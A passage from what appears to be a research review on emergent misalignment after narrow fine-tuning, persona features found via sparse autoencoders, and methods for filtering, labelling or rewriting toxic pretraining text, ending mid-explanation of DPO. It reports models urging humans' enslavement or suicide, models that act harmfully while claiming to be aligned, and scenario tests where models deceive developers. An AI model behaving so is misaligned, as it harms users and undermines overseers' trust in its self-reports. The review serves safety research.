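The best-known evidence comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered, without comment, with code that contained a security hole. Then they asked the model eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o rate the answers for harm. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, that is, harmful or contrary to human values, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. In some answers, the fine-tuned GPT-4o said AI should enslave humans, suggested hiring a hitman or praised Nazi ideology. They call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after further training on a narrow set of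 bad examples.

The control experiments fit the prediction. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but didn't become broadly malicious. The effect also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on post-training.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. That copy gave misaligned answers too, most often when the question had the same format as the training data. Neither the code nor the numbers contained an insult or a threat, so a toxicity classifier would not have flagged either.

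### Comparing a model before and after bad training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined GPT-4o's internals to find what had changed. They first showed that the effect also occurred outside code. They had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. In every field, only fine-tuning on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment.

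Wang and colleagues' main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity, and researchers can often tell what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's original training text, so its 2.1 million features reflect concepts from before the bad fine-tuning. They then worked in four steps.

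1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that can bring out misaligned answers, and recorded the average activity of every feature in each model.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original model towards each of these features and misaligned models away from it, using only strengths at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten features stood out for increasing misalignment in the original model, and these could also suppress it in the misaligned ones.
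4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most strongly.

Fine-tuning also changes features unrelated to harm, such as those for the layout of an answer, so steering helps identify which features contribute to the malicious behavior. If adding a feature makes the original model malicious and subtracting it makes a malicious model's answers harmless, the feature helps cause the behavior.

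The most powerful of the ten features ranked tenth by increase in activity. To interpret it, Wang and colleagues looked at where it was active in WebText, GPT-2's training data, and in real conversations with chatbots. In WebText, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In the conversations, it was active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, particularly those that tell the model to adopt a persona. Steering GPT-4o towards the feature made it answer like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature, and the rise in its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

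Six of the other nine features responded to forms of sarcasm or mockery: sarcastic bad advice, satire, sarcastic fictional characters, mock instructions on what not to do, understatement and scathing reviews. Different features also produced different behaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas the satire feature did cause factual errors.

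Wang and colleagues offer an explanation similar to that of Marks and colleagues. The model learns malicious and sarcastic characters from its original training text. When fine-tuning rewards wrong answers, the model can easily predict them by making such a character more active, which also brings out the character's other behaviour.

Most of the damage was easy to reverse. After the insecure-code training, 35 training steps with four examples of secure code each reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the bad training had been about code. The figure in the abstract is "a few hundred benign samples". But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour remained above its original level.

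Almost all of these training examples were machine-written. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material instead, including wrong answers to mathematics questions and vulnerable code from real projects, misalignment rose only when incoherence did too. Among the coherent models, misalignment stayed below 1%. Harmless human-written text had nearly the same effect as the bad text, so the researchers think this misalignment is probably a different phenomenon.

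### From the features back to web pages

If a hostile character comes from the original training text, it should be possible to find the kind of text that produced it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, then compared the two copies. Changes caused only by training on the field, such as medicine or law, appear in both copies and cancel out.

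The harmful advice covered medicine, law and security, and was subtle because its makers had filtered out openly harmful answers. Vetter and colleagues asked each copy the eight standard questions 30 times, and a language model judged the 240 answers. Between 16.7% and 35.0% of answers were misaligned after harmful advice, and at most 0.4% after good advice.

Training on harmful advice made features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play more active, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity less active. Most of the 200 features whose activity had increased most had no obvious connection to harm, so the researchers picked about 30 plausible ones per model by hand. About a fifth of these produced misaligned answers when an aligned model was steered towards them.

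| Model | Strongest feature, as labelled in the paper | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The fine-tuning figures are the highest in the paper's results by field. The paper's summary gives lower maximums for Llama and Qwen, and by those figures steering looks stronger than fine-tuning in Llama too.

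The Gemma 3 feature resembles OpenAI's toxic persona and is active on requests that push the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. When steered towards this feature, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, though it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. Steering towards randomly chosen features from the same top 200 rarely had such an effect in the three models where Vetter and colleagues tried it. In Llama, strengthening a feature for statements about the assistant's role instead reduced the misalignment caused by bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%.

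Vetter and colleagues then took a million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, and measured how strongly each page activated 23 of the harmful features. They read the top pages for each feature and found three recurring patterns:

- **Villains.** These pages described or voiced dark fictional characters, often on fan sites or in role-play.
- **Domination.** These concerned coercive control, submission and violence that the writer presented as justified. They also included first-person accounts of abuse, so some of the pages described hostility without expressing any.
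- **Mockery.** These pages varied widely in topic but shared an ironic, cynical tone. Many came from blogs and opinion posts.

This attribution is correlational. The pages that activate a feature in a finished model may not be the ones the model learned it from. The million pages are also only a proxy for the training data, which the developers of the four models haven't published. A direct test would add or remove such pages before training and check whether the feature formed, but Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford one.

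They tested whether fine-tuning on the pages causes misalignment. They paired pages that strongly activated a feature with machine-written questions, cleaned up the formatting and trained models to answer each question with its page. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write new question-and-answer pairs, using each page only as a source of ideas. They repeated both procedures with randomly chosen pages. The results below are for Gemma 3 27B, with 1,000 examples and the same learning rate throughout.

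| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages that activate the feature | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Random human-written pages | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Synthetic pairs seeded from pages that activate the feature | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs seeded from random pages | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Human-written pages chosen for a feature made at most 4.6% of any model's answers misaligned. Gentler training kept the models more coherent but produced even less misalignment. The synthetic pairs also worked across models. After training on pairs based on Gemma 3's feature, up to 10.8% of Gemma 2's answers were misaligned.

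So training on web pages about villains was not enough to make the assistant act like one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one, and that replies in the assistant's own format do this more efficiently than web pages. The machine-written phrasing could also be responsible, because the synthetic pairs differed from the pages in wording as well as format. Fine-tuning on human-written questions and answers about the same themes would separate the two explanations. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, fine-tuning on conversations made replies more toxic, which suggests that human-written text can change a model's manner when the text is already a dialogue.

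Part of the gap between 10.4% and 4.0% may reflect harmful content in general rather than the feature in particular. The chosen pages had passed a filter that favoured harmful content, whereas Vetter and colleagues used all 1,100 random pages they drew. Across the four comparisons they could make, pairs seeded from the chosen pages had about 2.3 times the odds of producing a misaligned answer, but only the Gemma 3 comparison in the table was statistically significant by itself.

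### Models that act harmfully and call themselves aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that whether a model describes itself as malicious after bad training depends on the training data, so bad training may not simply give the Assistant a malicious character. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples and asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

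Copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. For about nine in ten questions, at least one of their ten answers was harmful. Weckauff and colleagues call this a coherent persona. Copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice showed an inverted persona. They chose the aligned description every time, but gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions respectively.

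The same split appeared when the researchers showed each model one of its own replies next to a substitute and asked which it was more likely to write. The financial-advice model picked its own harmful replies 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmful replies 14% of the time, but its harmless ones 97%. Asking a model about its own character is therefore an unreliable safety check.

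The persona account is consistent with the inverted pattern, since a deceitful character would claim to be harmless. But the account is also consistent with a harmful model admitting that it is harmful, so it can't predict which answer a given model will give. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data may instead strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without changing those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for these two sets of traits were nearly at right angles inside every model.

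Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that training that makes a model misaligned also damages its ability to keep characters apart. They had models play 100 different people and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 in 19% of cases, which rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Each character's answers also became less consistent between attempts. Scores on the MMLU exam showed no detectable loss, so a general decline in ability is an unlikely explanation. A misaligned model may therefore be playing a darker character and also playing all its characters more crudely.

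Part of the effect probably has a simpler explanation, which is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues. The "brain rot" experiments support this, since even clean web text made a chat model riskier. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests.

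### How far the measurements can be trusted

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like failings in AI often claims more than its evidence supports. When they rescored one set of answers with different judge models and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many studies also use fewer than 50 questions. The judge is usually told that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful, which could bias the ratings.

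Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual text also produced misaligned answers. The rate was 5.9% of coherent answers after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological themes. Some of the misalignment that researchers attribute to a malicious character may therefore come from training on unusual text of any kind.

Each of these points has a reply. Vetter and colleagues cite a study that used the standard judging setup and found that the judge agreed with two human raters on 91% and 93% of answers. A biased judge also can't easily explain differences within one study, because it rates every model in the same way. And the largest effects, 35% after fine-tuning and 62% under steering, are far above both 12.9% and the 5.9% from harmless text. The objection applies much more strongly to the gap between 10.4% and 4.0% for synthetic pairs.

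Gupta and colleagues also distinguish between showing that a behaviour occurs, showing that it has harmful effects in realistic use, and showing what causes it. Steering is an intervention, so the steering experiments are evidence about causes, at least for the features. No intervention supports the link from features to web pages. The answers to eight odd questions also don't show that these models would harm actual users.

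Role-play is harder to rule out. Three of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found represent fiction or first-person storytelling in general, with no particular connection to malice. A model that talks about enslaving humanity may have started writing a story about an evil machine. This makes little difference to a user who receives dangerous advice, but it affects whether "malicious" is the right description of the model.

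*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses several of these criticisms with a new benchmark. It tests eight open models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets with a single procedure, and counts only behaviour that is outside the training topic and doesn't result from lost ability. Gupta and colleagues accept that preliminary evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, but they object to presenting it as settled.

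### Swearing and insults

Misalignment scores combine insults with dangerous advice and talk of conquest, so they don't show how often a model insulted anyone. Two smaller results are more directly about insults.

OpenAI gave one version of GPT-4o no refusal training and trained it to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults. Wang and colleagues found that 7% of its answers were misaligned before any fine-tuning on bad data. About half of these recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Most of the rest were lists of insults or reckless instructions that nobody had asked for. Training a model to be abusive on request may therefore make it abusive unprompted. However, this model's training covered many kinds of harmful request, and the researchers didn't isolate the effect of the insults.

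The other is a 2025 experiment, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. One model answered questions about random Wikipedia topics, and another rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models checked the rewrites and rejected any that were hostile to the reader or demeaned a group. The experimenter fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the roughly 2,000 that remained and trained a control copy on the original, polite answers.

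The judge model rated the swearing copy as badly misaligned, but it marked down harmless answers for their language even after the experimenter told it to ignore tone. The experimenter therefore read the 75 worst-rated answers and found only 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. The control copy gave no malicious answers. Because the 75 covers only the worst-rated answers, 10 in 75 is not a misalignment rate.

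The two kinds of training produced different characters. Models trained on insecure code talked of enslaving humans and gave malicious advice, often in polite language. The model trained to swear resembled a rude person. When a user mentioned being bored, it mocked the user but also asked what was wrong and offered to help. When granted a wish, it asked in one answer for an FBI file about a rock band and in another, more disturbingly, for help tracking down a woman who had left.

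The mockery appeared even though the checks were meant to remove hostility towards the reader from the training answers. The model seems to have generalised from swearing to insulting people, as the persona account would predict, since the two often go together in human writing. It generalised to serious malice much less often. Insulting language and harmful intent thus seem partly separate, and a model can acquire either without much of the other.

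The study tested only one small model, and one person did most of the rating, with relatives checking ten of the judgements. The control used ordinary encyclopedia-style answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of swearing from the effect of training on unusual text. Gupta and colleagues' 4.5% figure for scatological but harmless text came from the same Llama model, which suggests that unusual text alone could account for some of the malicious answers.

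## Removing or rewriting hostile text before training

If a model learns its hostile characters from its training text, the obvious remedy is to remove the hostility from the text before training. Waiting until after training may also make the hostility harder to remove. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* compared models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters and found that, given the same training text, large models were about as toxic as small ones but harder to detoxify. However, in the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues, models trained on some abuse were easier to correct afterwards.

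The methods differ mainly in how much text they affect. A word list filter deletes a whole page because of one word, while the most precise method targets only a few tokens on the page.

### Word lists

C4, the web collection that Li and colleagues used as their clean text, excludes every page containing a word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

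A word list filters pages without regard to context. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) took a sample of 100,000 deleted pages and sorted them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. When the researchers read a sample of these, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

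The researchers also estimated each page's dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English. The true gap may be smaller, because a reclaimed slur would get a page deleted and could also make the model more likely to label it African American English. The researchers still advised against using any word list to filter web data, and noted that hateful writing, such as innuendo, often contains no listed word.

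### Document classifiers

A classifier gives each page a toxicity score, and the developer deletes pages that score above a chosen cut-off. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the effect by training models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on different versions of C4. They started from a copy that still contained the pages C4's word list would remove, and made the other versions by applying Perspective API at one of five cut-offs, the word list, or an "inverse" filter that removed the least toxic pages.

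The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations per prompt. The last two columns show the percentage change from the unfiltered model in detecting toxic text and in answering questions, after fine-tuning on each task.

| Filter | Text removed | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Detecting toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
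| Score above 0.9 | 5% | 81.1% | 40.3% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 14% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 24% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 39% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Word list | 21% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −1.8 | not reported |
| Inverse (least toxic pages) | 8% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4 | +1.7 |

At a cut-off of 0.7, the classifier reduced toxic output about as much as the word list while deleting a third less text. Even with the strictest filter, which deleted 39% of the collection, the model still produced at least one toxic continuation for more than half of the toxic prompts.

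Filtering also made the models worse at recognising abuse, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them for moderation. The model trained on the largest share of toxic text was the best at this task. Longpre and colleagues suggest that question answering may have suffered simply because the models had less text to learn from. Another of their results makes that explanation unlikely, since removing the 27% of C4 that a different classifier rated lowest in quality raised question-answering scores by 1.2%. Toxic pages may instead contain a lot of useful material. In C4 they were about 2.5 times as long as average, and in the Pile, a more varied collection, books were both the most toxic source and among the highest in predicted quality.

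The same cut-off can remove very different amounts of text in different experiments. Here a quarter of C4 scored above 0.5, whereas Gehman and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of documents in two other web collections scored that high. Differences in the collections, the version of the classifier or the treatment of long pages could contribute, so a developer can't assume that a cut-off from one paper will remove the same share of text elsewhere.

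*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) shows more directly what a filtered model fails to learn. Researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 filtered at very low toxicity cut-offs, then measured the prediction loss per token on pages the models hadn't seen. With the strictest filter, the loss on highly toxic pages rose from 2.62 to 3.52, which is like choosing among 34 equally likely tokens instead of 14. On the least toxic pages it rose only from 2.30 to 2.47. The filter mostly made the model worse at predicting toxic text, as intended.

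That small loss may not affect all groups equally. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One trained the model further on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, and the other three were applied while it generated text. To keep the content constant, they compared harmless tweets in African American English with White-aligned English versions of the same tweets. They also collected harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

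The treated models got worse at predicting all of these tweets, especially those in African American English and those mentioning minorities. One method raised perplexity, the effective number of tokens the model is choosing among, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets mentioning minorities. Stronger treatment widened the gap. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled data. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often judge it to be toxic, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect as a sign of toxicity. It learns to treat the names of groups that are often abused the same way.

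A survey, *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), cites both papers as evidence that cleaning the training data marginalises minorities. This slightly overstates what Xu and colleagues found, because their methods all started from a model that had already been trained. The biased labels they describe would affect a data filter too, but their figures don't show by how much. Those figures also come from GPT-2 and the classifiers of 2021, so they are poor estimates for a filter built today.

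### Labelling toxic text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, kept the toxic text and labeled it. They split a large collection into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. Their INST method added a sentence such as "This is a toxic post." to the start of most samples that scored 0.5 or more, and a sentence calling the text non-toxic to the start of most that scored below 0.1. Their MEDA method used a number as the label, "toxicity: 0.5" or "toxicity: 0.1". INST left about 65% of samples unlabeled, so the model also learned from ordinary text.

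The labels work through normal next-token training. Insults are more likely after a "toxic" label, so the model gets a lower penalty if it uses the label to make its predictions. Once the model is in use, the developer puts the non-toxic label in front of every prompt.

Across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, INST with this label cut average toxicity probability by 61%, to 0.14. Replacing the toxic samples with non-toxic ones cut it by only 17%. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%. Neither method noticeably harmed performance on five general language tests.

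Almost all of INST's advantage came from the label in the prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues put the label's contribution at 54 percentage points, which leaves a reduction in toxicity of about 7% without it, less than filtering achieved. The training taught the model to tell toxic text from non-toxic text but barely changed what it wrote by default. The researchers acknowledge that putting the toxic label in front of a prompt makes the model write toxic text. Any user could do this with an openly released base model.

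Labels also reproduce the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective API gives a calmly worded sneer a low score, INST presents it to the model as non-toxic writing. Finer labels didn't help. In a small model, using the exact scores instead of two fixed numbers reduced toxicity probability by 7%, compared with 36% for MEDA.

Longpre and colleagues found that models got worse at detecting toxic text when it was deleted from their training data without being replaced. Replacing it may avoid this loss. In these experiments, models trained with toxic samples replaced became 2.5% better at recognising offensive text. In a separate test, Prabhumoye and colleagues deleted whole toxic documents, 2.5% of the total, without replacing them, and detection got 8% worse. That drop is surprisingly large for such a small change to the data, and some of it may be chance.

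### Rewriting hateful text

Deleting a hostile page also deletes whatever else it says. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tried to keep the content by having a language model rewrite it. They worked on a dataset of hateful statements about social groups. Their method, HSPD, has three steps:

1. A language model with 3 billion parameters receives a hateful text and an instruction to rewrite it harmlessly while keeping its meaning.
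2. A smaller model, fine-tuned on hateful text, runs alongside. At each token, the software compares the two models' probabilities and lowers the scores of tokens that the hateful model favours more strongly.
3. The software collects several rewrites at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

The strength of the second step depends on how far apart the two models are. If δ is the distance between their probabilities, the strength is

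α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

This value is 0 when the models agree, and the software then barely restricts the rewriting model's output. It rises to 0.41 when δ is 1 and 0.71 when δ is 10, but never reaches 1. A larger α makes the software suppress more tokens, and each one more strongly.

In the third step, each rewrite's score is the average of its non-toxicity (1 minus its toxicity) and its similarity to the original. A rewrite with a toxicity of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.85, which is higher than the 0.79 for a cleaner rewrite with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.60.

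Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, on the rewritten texts. Its toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 and its expected maximum toxicity from 0.54 to 0.20, a reduction of roughly two-thirds on both measures. Their abstract reports smaller drops, from 0.42 and 0.43, because it compares the results with the best earlier methods instead of the untreated model. HSPD also reduced toxicity in three models of about 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B, whose toxicity probability fell from 0.59 to 0.16.

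These experiments don't test the paper's claim that the method stops a model from learning toxicity in the first place, because all four models had already trained on their original web text before they were fine-tuned on the rewrites. Gehman and colleagues had already greatly reduced GPT-2's toxicity by training it further on non-toxic documents, so some of HSPD's effect may come from training on harmless text of any kind. But the rewriting method also made a difference. Fine-tuning on rewrites made with the instruction alone lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability only to 0.48, while adding the second step lowered it to 0.26. The second step helped much less when a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, which suggests that a model that is better at rewriting may need only the instruction.

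The treated models wrote worse. GPT2-XL's perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 and LLaMA2's from 7.5 to 18.4. GPT2-XL also became more repetitive, and a measure of the variety of its word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Its score on the MMLU exam fell by only one point, but the score was already low at 32%, so it had little room to fall.

A more basic problem is that a faithful rewrite of a hateful claim may remove the rude words but keep the claim. Shao and colleagues warn that people could misuse such methods to write harmful text that looks "superficially safe". They used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to grade the trained models, so politely worded prejudice could pass both checks.

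### Penalising individual tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, searched for the particular tokens in the training text that make a model toxic. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if it trained slightly more on a given piece of text. In simplified form, the score of a token is

S = (g_toxic − g_safe) · H⁻¹ g_token.

Here g_token is the direction in which training on the token pushes the model's parameters. Moving the parameters along g_toxic would make a set of toxic completions more likely, and moving them along g_safe would do the same for a set of harmless ones. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the training loss is to each change. A high score means learning to predict the token also pushes the model towards toxic completions. Subtracting g_safe keeps tokens such as "the" from scoring high just because they help with completions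 of every kind.

Simply deleting influential documents didn't work. In a preliminary test without the subtraction, Coalson and colleagues scored whole documents and removed up to 10% of the collection, which reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the collection reduced toxicity by a third but raised perplexity by 21%.

IF-Guide therefore keeps the documents and changes how the model trains on them. It selects the 1% of tokens with the highest scores, starting with documents that contain many of them, and adds the tokens on either side of each, up to a total of 2% of the training text. For all other tokens, the penalty is the usual −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. For the selected tokens, the sign is reversed, so the penalty is lower when the model gives them a low probability. This trains the model not to produce insults, whereas a filter only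 removes them from the training text.

Coalson and colleagues compared the method with a word list and a document classifier. They trained each model from scratch on the same billion tokens of web text, replacing whatever the filters removed. The results below are for Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion parameters. Two toxicity classifiers scored the same continuations, one measuring mostly overt toxicity and the other trained to detect implicit toxicity.

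| Method | Toxicity probability, overt | Toxicity probability, implicit | Perplexity | Accuracy predicting a story's last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.563 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Word list | 0.448 | 0.455 | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Document classifier | 0.357 | 0.410 | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.230 | 22.2 | 46.4% |

Every method worked less well on implicit toxicity. IF-Guide cut the overt measure by 89% and the implicit measure by 59%, while the document classifier cut them by 40% and 27%. The classifier used to measure implicit toxicity probably also flags many open insults, so the reduction in purely implicit hostility could be even smaller. The overt figure may also be too high, because Coalson and colleagues used the same classifier to choose the toxic examples and to grade the models. They took those examples from the same benchmark as the test prompts, although no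 prompt appeared in both.

IF-Guide also weakened language skills, raising perplexity by almost a fifth. Coalson and colleagues expect this increase to shrink with more training text, but they lacked the resources to check. When they used IF-Guide to train existing models further instead, perplexity rose by at most 0.5% and toxicity probability still fell to between a quarter and an eighth of its original level.

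Scoring training text can take little computing time. A 1-billion-parameter model took 145 hours to score a billion tokens on one high-end graphics processor. A much smaller model, with some shortcuts, took 7.5 hours, and its choices worked nearly as well. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 7,500 processor-hours, which a large developer could easily supply.

A test by Coalson and colleagues suggests that their IF-Guide model did learn toxic concepts, although they argue that their models never do. They found the direction in the model's final layer that separates toxic prompts from non-toxic ones, then shifted the model's activity along it. Adding the direction had no effect, but subtracting it made the model produce toxic text for every prompt. They interpret the direction as actively suppressing toxicity. If they are right, the model could still write abuse but had acquired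 a strong tendency not to.

### Adding good examples

*Alignment Pretraining* compared removing bad examples with adding good ones, using text about AI systems rather than abusive text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000, and replaced the removed text. For another, they kept all the text and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a temptation and behaves well. For a third, they added documents in which the AI behaves badly.

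The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. There were two sets of scenarios, and the added documents covered the situations in only one of them.

| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
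| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The results on the second set of questions show that the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular situations. However, the added documents matched the test unusually closely, since both were about AI systems making high-stakes choices. The test also only required picking one of two options, which is much easier than behaving well in a long conversation.

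The advantage persisted after post-training. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the model trained with added good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained with added bad examples also ended up better than the unfiltered one, much as the 4chan-trained model had. Good examples introduced only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as examples spread throughout, so a developer could train an existing model on them. Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points and didn't protect the model against emergent misalignment.

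*Alignment Pretraining* links its result to the 4chan experiment and to Maini and colleagues (2025), who also found that some toxic text in the training data can lead to safer models. Many of the good examples describe the AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it, so they contain both the bad option and the reason to avoid it. Nobody has shown that the same approach works for insults. A comparable test would add conversations in which someone answers abuse calmly to the training data and check whether the model becomes less abusive.

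### What developers have disclosed

Developers have published little about how they filter hostile text. Longpre and colleagues listed 17 well-known models released up to early 2023 and found a documented toxicity filter for only four. Google's T5 used the C4 word list, and its chatbot model LaMDA used a classifier on dialogue. DeepMind's Chinchilla used Google's SafeSearch filter, and the open model BLOOM had a filter for pornography. Developers who named their filters rarely explained why they chose them or what effect the filters had. OpenAI and Google didn't describe how they selected data for their most prominent models of 2023.

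By contrast, all 17 models had some kind of quality filter, intended to remove junk or to favour text resembling books and Wikipedia. Such a filter can make a base model more toxic than if it had been trained on all the text. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, removing the 27% of C4 with the lowest quality scores increased toxic output by 11%.

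## What preference and refusal training changes inside the model

Data filters leave much of the hostile text in place, so most of an assistant's civility has to come from post-training. That training could erase the parts of the model that produce abuse, or leave them intact and make the model less likely to use them. In the second case, a small change could make the model abusive again.

### Turning a choice between two replies into a loss

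Preference training starts with two replies to the same prompt. Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test again." One reply is sympathetic and the other calls the user an idiot. A rater, or another model that follows written guidelines, picks the sympathetic one. Training uses only that choice; nobody marks the insulting words or explains what is wrong with them.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score replies to match the raters' choices. They usually assume that the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is σ(score of A − score of B). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of 2 means 88%. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring replies, with a deduction for moving too far from the original model.

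DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does the same job without a separate reward model. The loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred reply and y_l the rejected one.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole reply y, which is the product of its token probabilities.
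- π_ref(y | x) is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before preference training.
- β is a positive number that sets how closely the model has to stay to the reference.

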